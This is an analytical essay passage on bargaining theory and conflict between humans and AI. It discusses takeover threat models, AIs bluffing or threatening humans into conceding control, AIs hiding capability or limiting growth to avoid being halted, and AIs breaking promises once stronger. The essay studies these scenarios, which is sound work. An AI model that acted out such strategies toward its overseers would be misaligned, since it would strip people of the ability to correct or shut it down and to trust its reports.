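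*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026) lists eight conditions an event must meet to bring about effective action. It must be likely to happen and come early enough for people to respond. It must also be vivid, sudden and unexpected. People must blame AI for it and turn against further AI development, and someone must have a workable policy ready. The post considers AI-caused pandemics, military uses of AI and cyberattacks on infrastructure, and concludes that there may well be no warning that leads to an adequate response.

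The post leaves rogue AIs to later work, but a failed takeover would probably meet some of its conditions better than those events. Investigators might never establish that AI had helped someone create a new virus, whereas an AI that openly attacked people would be much easier to blame. People would also find it harder to argue that the solution was to build more powerful AI. But if people were already used to AIs breaking into computer networks, they might treat a failed takeover as another such incident.

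A failed attempt could also make people overconfident. AIs that overrate themselves attack too early and lose, while AIs that judge themselves accurately wait until they are likely to win. Most of the early attempts people saw would therefore come from weak AIs, and anyone who judged all AIs by those attempts would underrate the ones still waiting.

### Handing over control without a threat

People might also give AIs control without being threatened, because they overestimate how well the AIs can do a job. A hospital might let an AI manage its supplies because it did well in a trial, then dismiss the staff who used to do the work. When the AI makes serious mistakes, the hospital has nobody left to take over. If banks, power companies and government departments all did the same, humans could become dependent on AIs that could never have seized control by force.

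The error here is about the AI's competence at ordinary work, but giving an AI more control can also make it stronger. An AI has a better chance of winning a conflict once it runs a power grid.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a similar loss of control that does not depend on anyone overestimating AI. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to take part. If AIs can do the same work better and more cheaply, organisations that use them will outcompete those that don't, and institutions will have less reason to serve human interests. No AI has to plan a takeover, and a manager who understands what AI can do may feel even more pressure to adopt it. Better estimates of AI capability would therefore prevent a handover to incompetent AIs, but could speed up this loss of control.

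### Which error is worse?

While AIs are weak, humans lose little by underrating them, so most of the danger comes from overrating them. METR judged that Anthropic's models posed little risk in July 2026, mainly because their capabilities were limited. If that is right, giving in to a current model's threats or relying on it for vital work is more dangerous than dismissing it. Underrating AIs becomes more dangerous as they grow stronger, particularly among people whose impressions of AI are out of date.

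It is speculative to infer from people's low forecasts of AI progress that they would also underestimate an AI's chance of winning a conflict. It is also a guess that premature concession is unlikely while developers can still switch a system off without losing much. No government has yet faced a serious demand from an AI.

The errors also differ in severity. With the numbers used here, humans get an average of 0.1 if they underrate a strong AI, 0.3 if they concede too much to a weak one and 0.6 if they attack a weak one. So if they overrate a weak AI, attacking it is better for them than giving way. If their losses from conflict exceeded 0.4, they would expect less than 0.3 from attacking, and giving way would be better.

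Some people argue that losing control to AIs would not always be a disaster. In their view, a future in which AIs lawfully acquire most of the world's wealth could be good, and would at least be much better than a violent takeover. This argument applies better to a gradual, voluntary handover than to a concession that an AI won by bluffing, which humans would have refused if they had known the truth.

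A needless attack that humans win is probably the easiest mistake to undo. They can build another AI, although they lose whatever the first would have done for them, and later AIs may trust them less. If an AI seizes power by surprise, humans cannot correct their error. They can reverse a premature concession only if they notice in time that the AI is weaker than they thought, which requires them to get better at judging its strength while it grows stronger.

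## Would knowing the AI's strength be enough to keep the peace?

Judging an AI's strength more accurately helps humans only if ignorance of that strength is what prevents a good settlement, and the obstacle may be something else. The AI could be so strong that no settlement would leave humans much. It could be gaining strength so quickly that they would rather fight it now than bargain with it later. They might also have no reason to believe its promises.

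### An AI too strong to bargain with

An AI refuses any share worth less to it than fighting, so a settlement leaves humans at most 1 - p + c_A. If the AI's probability of winning, p, is 0.99 and its cost of fighting, c_A, is 0.01, humans can keep a share of at most 0.02, even if they know both numbers exactly.

Accepting 0.02 could still save humans' lives. If a conflict would cause them a loss of 0.5, fighting is worth 0.01 - 0.5 = -0.49 to them, which is far worse than 0.02.

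Goldstein considers only AIs of roughly human-level power. These AIs could carry out cyberattacks, drone attacks or bioterrorism, but would find it difficult to decide whether to fight. Goldstein compares stronger AIs to people who step on ant-hills.

Humans can extract little more from a much stronger AI than the resources it would use to defeat them. That might be very little, since releasing a pathogen or destroying food supplies would take far fewer resources than humans use. Humans could threaten to wreck factories and data centres, but an AI spread across the world might survive even a nuclear war. The resources humans could extract might not be enough to live on. Housing eight billion people as densely as Bangladesh does would take about 4% of the world's land, and farming now uses about a third.

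A small share could be enough for humans if AI made their resources much more productive. In the model Mohseni uses for calculations, humans are as well off as before AI if they keep a share of 1/s, where s is how many times more productive AI has made their resources. If s is 50, a share of 0.02 is enough. But growth on that scale would not give an AI that does not care about humans a reason to leave them even that much.

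Mohseni also counts the leverage humans have because the AI needs human workers and institutions, which the simple formula omits. Suppose an AI could produce 70% of its full output without humans, and a conflict would destroy another 5%. It would accept any deal that left humans less than 35% of all resources. Once it no longer needed them, the limit would fall to 5%, and the same damage would matter less as its output grew. Humans therefore need to know how much an AI still depends on them as well as how likely it is to win.

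Barnett doubts that humans will ever face one AI this strong. Power is usually spread among many people, companies and countries, and he expects it to be spread among AIs from rival developers too. An AI that broke a shared system of law and trade would have to fight the others who relied on that system. This would raise c_A. If it rose from 0.01 to 0.2, humans could keep up to 0.21.

The other AIs might prefer to share the spoils, though. Barnett's answer is to give AIs legal rights, so that they have less reason to unite against humans. Mohseni shows that AIs competing to work with humans would bid up the human share, but only to what human cooperation is worth to them, which falls to nothing once they can do without it. Barnett's argument is a good reason to doubt that a single AI will dominate, but it is less reassuring about a world in which many AIs are strong and none needs people.

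### An AI that is getting stronger

The section before last described how humans might attack an AI because they overestimated how strong it would become. They could have the same reason to attack even if their estimate were accurate.

Suppose control of everything in dispute is worth 1 in each of two periods. The AI would win a conflict with probability 0.1 in the first period and 0.8 in the second, and a conflict would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. Whoever wins a conflict in the first period controls everything in both periods. Humans make the offers, and both sides know all of these numbers.

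- If humans attack at once, they expect 2 × 0.9 - 0.1 = 1.7.
- If they keep the peace, they can keep everything in the first period, worth 1. In the second they must give the AI 0.7 and keep 0.3, for a total of 1.3.

Humans therefore attack. Both sides would prefer a deal in which the AI took nothing at first and 0.2 later. Humans would get 1.8 and the AI would get 0.2, which is more than the 0.1 it expects from an early war. But once the AI was strong, it could refuse 0.2 and demand 0.7, and humans know this in advance.

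In this example, humans launch a preventive attack if the AI's later chance of winning will exceed twice its present chance plus the combined costs of fighting. For an AI whose present chance is 0.1, that limit is 0.4, so humans would attack if its chance were going to rise to 0.5 but not if it were going to rise only to 0.3.

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AIs to grow quickly: developers keep adding data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AIs may increasingly improve themselves. Gradual growth is less dangerous because rational sides may be able to keep adjusting their bargain as power shifts. A sudden jump gives the declining side little time to find allies or build defences.

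Some possible bargains would themselves shift the balance of power. If humans let an AI improve itself, even within limits, it becomes stronger, and if the AI accepts an off-switch, it becomes weaker. Whichever side gave way would then have to trust the other not to exploit its new advantage.

A rising AI could also expect an attack and strike first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a security dilemma in which humans fear that AI will gain the upper hand, AI fears that humans will shut it down, and both may have reason to strike first even though they would rather cooperate. For example, suppose the two sides are dividing something worth 1, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting. If the AI would win 70% of the time by striking first and 40% of the time if humans struck first, then striking first is worth 0.6 to the AI and 0.5 to humans. Those add up to more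 than 1, so under any division at least one side would gain by attacking.

Powell treats preventive wars, first strikes and disputes over things that confer future power as versions of the same problem. In each case power can shift so far and so fast that the side about to gain cannot promise enough to the side about to lose. He adds that informed rivals might also fight because deterring an attack forever may cost more than removing the threat.

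Suppose everything in dispute is worth 1 a year to humans and they discount the future at 5% a year, so keeping it forever is worth 20. Guarding against the AI takes away 0.15 a year, or 3 in total, which leaves 17. If they could instead attack with a 90% chance of success and one-off losses of 0.5, they would expect 17.5, so they would attack even though they could have held the AI off indefinitely.

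Long civil wars are some evidence that a lack of information is often not the main obstacle to peace. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 39 lasted at least ten years. Powell cites Fearon's observation that after a few years the fighters usually understand each other's capabilities and tactics well. Fearon and Jin later showed that hidden strength could still prolong such wars, so their length alone is not conclusive.

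Experiments can separate the two causes more cleanly. In Quek's *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015), laboratory participants played bargaining games with and without private information and with and without a commitment problem. The commitment problem sharply increased conflict. When power was shifting, private information made no significant difference. This fairly directly supports the view that revealing an AI's strength would not prevent a conflict over its growth. But the participants were bargaining over small sums of money, and the lack of a significant difference does not show that private information had no effect. The result also applies only to shifting power, while bargaining theory expects private information to matter most when power is stable.

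### Halting the AI instead of fighting it

Humans might be able to stop an AI's growth without a war. Mohseni's Proposition 5 covers two periods, and the AI cares about humans to the same degree in both. After the first period, humans can stop the AI from becoming more capable and independent, in which case both sides keep what they have. If humans allow the change, they must make a new agreement with a stronger AI.

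Humans halt whenever they expect the new agreement to leave them worse off than the old one. If they would halt at one level of the AI's independence and bargaining power, they would also halt at any higher level. The halt is often wasteful, because the more capable AI could have produced enough to make both sides better off. If the AI could commit in the first period to giving humans a share in the second, there would be no wasteful halts.

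In Mohseni's worked example, the AI's output per unit of resources rises from 2 to 100. If the AI does not care about humans at all, they impose a wasteful halt in 65% of the second-period situations he tests. If the AI gives human welfare a weight of 0.8 out of 1, the figure rises to 86%, because a more caring AI gives humans a better deal in the first period, so they have more to lose. The figure falls to 43% at a weight of 0.99 and to zero at 0.998. These percentages depend on the range of situations he chose to test, so they are not forecasts, but they suggest that making an AI somewhat more considerate might not make humans more willing to let it grow.

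The proposition assumes that humans can always halt the AI without losing anything they already have. A real AI might resist, which would turn the halt into the preventive attack in the earlier example. Humans also have to know when to halt the AI, and an AI that expects to be halted has a reason to hide its capability.

### Would an AI keep its promises?

An AI that could bind itself to its promises would remove most of these difficulties. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, another page of their book's online supplement, that humans should not count on an AI doing this. In their example, a young AI that humans can still shut down offers them a large part of the future if they let it become a superintelligence.

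They give two reasons why a superintelligence would break the deal. First, it probably would not value honesty for its own sake. People evolved a dislike of cheating because they dealt repeatedly with the same partners, and training an AI is unlikely to produce the same instinct. Even people often break their word once they become much stronger than the other side, as European settlers did by breaking treaties with Native Americans. Second, humans would have no way to punish a superintelligence later.

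Even if an AI could commit itself, humans could not tell it from one that was lying or mistaken about its future self. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to buying a used car for $8,000 when a working one is worth $10,000 and a broken one is worth nothing. A buyer who cannot tell them apart should pay only if at least 80% of the cars work. If the salesmen can see that the buyer doesn't know the difference, they will offer the broken ones.

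Computer programs can sometimes solve this problem by reading each other's code. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a program called FairBot, which cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. Humans cannot read an AI's mind well enough to do the same. Even with a perfect estimate of the AI's strength, they would still not know how it will decide.

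Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep their deals, especially if developers have trained them to behave like honourable people. But they doubt that a weaker AI's promise would bind the smarter system it became, much as few adults feel bound by promises they made at age four. Their argument is therefore strongest for AIs that humans could no longer punish, and Goldstein's theory already excludes those. An AI of roughly human-level power would still have to worry about the consequences of breaking its word.

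The legal scholar Peter Salib and Goldstein rely on that worry. According to Mohseni, they propose giving AIs the right to make contracts and own property so that humans and AIs can trade repeatedly, to the benefit of both. An AI would keep such agreements in order to go on trading, even if it had no sense of honour.

Suppose an AI gains 0.05 a year from trade with humans and values each year's gain 95% as much as the previous year's. The future trade it would lose by breaking its agreements is worth 0.95 to it. If seizing human property would net it 0.5, it keeps its agreements. Now suppose it learns to make most of what humans used to sell it, and its gain from trade falls to 0.01 a year. Future trade is now worth only 0.19 to it, so it seizes the property.

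Mohseni objects that rights to trade protect humans only while trading is worth more to the AI than cheating, and the gains from trade disappear as the AI stops needing people. Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable AIs for a similar reason, noting that these AIs "may simply not need anything from humans". Courts could protect humans for longer by penalizing cheating, but someone has to enforce their rulings, and if the enforcer is another AI, humans need to trust that AI instead.

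The two sides of this dispute mostly describe different AIs. Contracts look promising for an AI that still needs human workers, chips or electricity, and much less so for one that needs none of these. But an AI of the first kind may become one of the second. Mohseni advises building ways to bind an AI to future terms while humans can still halt it, because later the AI's greater bargaining power would shape those terms too.

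### Could ignorance keep the peace?

Humans who attack an AI because they know it is growing stronger might have left it alone if they had known less. In the two-period example, suppose the AI's chance of winning will rise from 0.1 to either 0.8 or 0.2, and humans won't learn which until the second period. Peace is worth 1.3 to them if the AI becomes strong and 1.9 if it does not. An immediate attack is worth 1.7 in both cases, so humans attack only if they think the AI has more than a one-in-three chance of becoming strong.

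The table compares humans who know from the start how strong the AI will become with humans who know only the odds.

| Chance that the AI will become strong | What humans know | Chance of conflict | Humans' average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Which AI they face | 25% | 1.85 |
| 25% | Only the odds | 0 | 1.75 |
| 40% | Which AI they face | 40% | 1.82 |
| 40% | Only the odds | 100% | 1.70 |

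If 25% of AIs would become strong, humans who can't tell which ones keep the peace, but they later have to concede 0.7 to each strong AI. If 40% would become strong, they attack every AI, including the 60% that would have stayed weak. Knowing an AI's strength benefits humans in both cases, but it makes peace more likely only in the second.

*Peaceful Uncertainty* supports the hopeful side of this comparison. It models states that have to estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities, whereas earlier models assumed that states could foresee them. Shifts in power still cause some wars, but fewer than the earlier models predict, and tests on real power shifts and wars between states support this. The finding is less comforting when applied to AI, because people who judge an AI's future by its past would miss a sudden jump. They might therefore stay peaceful only because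 they did not see how much they were about to lose.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) reaches a similar view about countries that fear an American lead in AI. They would be hard to reassure if they were very confident that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it against them, but if they remained unsure, credible signs of restraint might be enough to stop them from starting a preventive war.

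Powell uses the years before the Second World War to show that some rivals instead become more likely to fight as they learn about each other. In 1938 Alexander Cadogan, a senior British official, thought that Hitler might be satisfied with Austria and the Sudetenland. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain became increasingly sure that it could not satisfy him. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he did not "see any way of accommodating him". But Britain was learning about Hitler's aims, so the case is weaker evidence about the effect of learning a rival's strength.

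The idea that ignorance is safer faces a good objection. The examples so far treat the AI's growth as something that just happens, but Debs and Monteiro point out that most large shifts in power between states come from deliberate military investment. A state has a reason not to arm if its rival can watch it, but if it can arm in secret, it may be tempted to do so and reveal its new strength once the rival is too late to prevent it.

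An AI that could choose how much to grow would face the same incentives. If humans saw it grow from 0.1 to 0.8, they would attack, and the AI could expect to get 0.1. If it stopped just short of 0.4, they would leave it alone and it would get almost 0.3 in the second period. Clear knowledge of the AI's strength would then keep the peace, because the AI would limit its growth to avoid an attack.

This works only if the AI controls its own growth. Its developers might make it stronger whether or not it wanted that, by adding computing power or training a more capable successor. Humans could in principle stop, but a company or country that stopped alone might fall behind a rival. Everyone could then see the AI getting stronger, and nobody would be in a position to prevent it. This is the situation in which accurate measurement seems most likely to lead to a preventive attack.

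### When does knowing decide the outcome?

Accurate knowledge of an AI's strength matters most when a settlement could leave humans with something worth having. Suppose that fighting would set the AI back by the equivalent of a tenth of what is in dispute, and that humans need at least a fifth of it to live tolerably. They can get that much in a settlement only if the AI's chance of winning is 0.9 or less. Above that, accurate knowledge can help them avoid a pointless fight but can't stop them from losing control. Knowledge can matter however weak the AI is, because people who overrate it may concede too early.

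The AI must also grow slowly enough that humans would not rather attack it now. How slowly depends on how much of the future is at stake. The table gives the highest future chance of winning the AI could have before humans would prefer to attack now, assuming combined costs of fighting of 0.2.

| AI's chance of winning now | Both periods equally long | Second period ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
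| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | Any | 0.57 |

When the periods are equally long, humans have a strong reason to attack only while the AI is weak. Once its chance of winning reaches 50%, an attack is no longer worthwhile, however strong the AI will become. When much more of the future is at stake, even a small expected rise justifies an attack at every level of AI strength in the table. A dispute over who controls the world could look like the second case, since the winner might keep control for a very long time. Higher losses from fighting would make humans less willing to attack. If the combined losses were 2 instead of 0.2, humans in the second case would tolerate a rise in the AI's chance of winning from 0.1 to 0.31, rather than only to 0.13.

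Rapid growth in an AI's strength also limits how long accurate knowledge of that strength stays useful. An AI's chance of winning a conflict may rise much more slowly than its test scores, but if that chance rose from 0.1 to 0.9 within a year or two, even humans who tracked it perfectly would have only that long to agree on terms. They would do best to settle early on how far the AI may grow, while they could still halt it.
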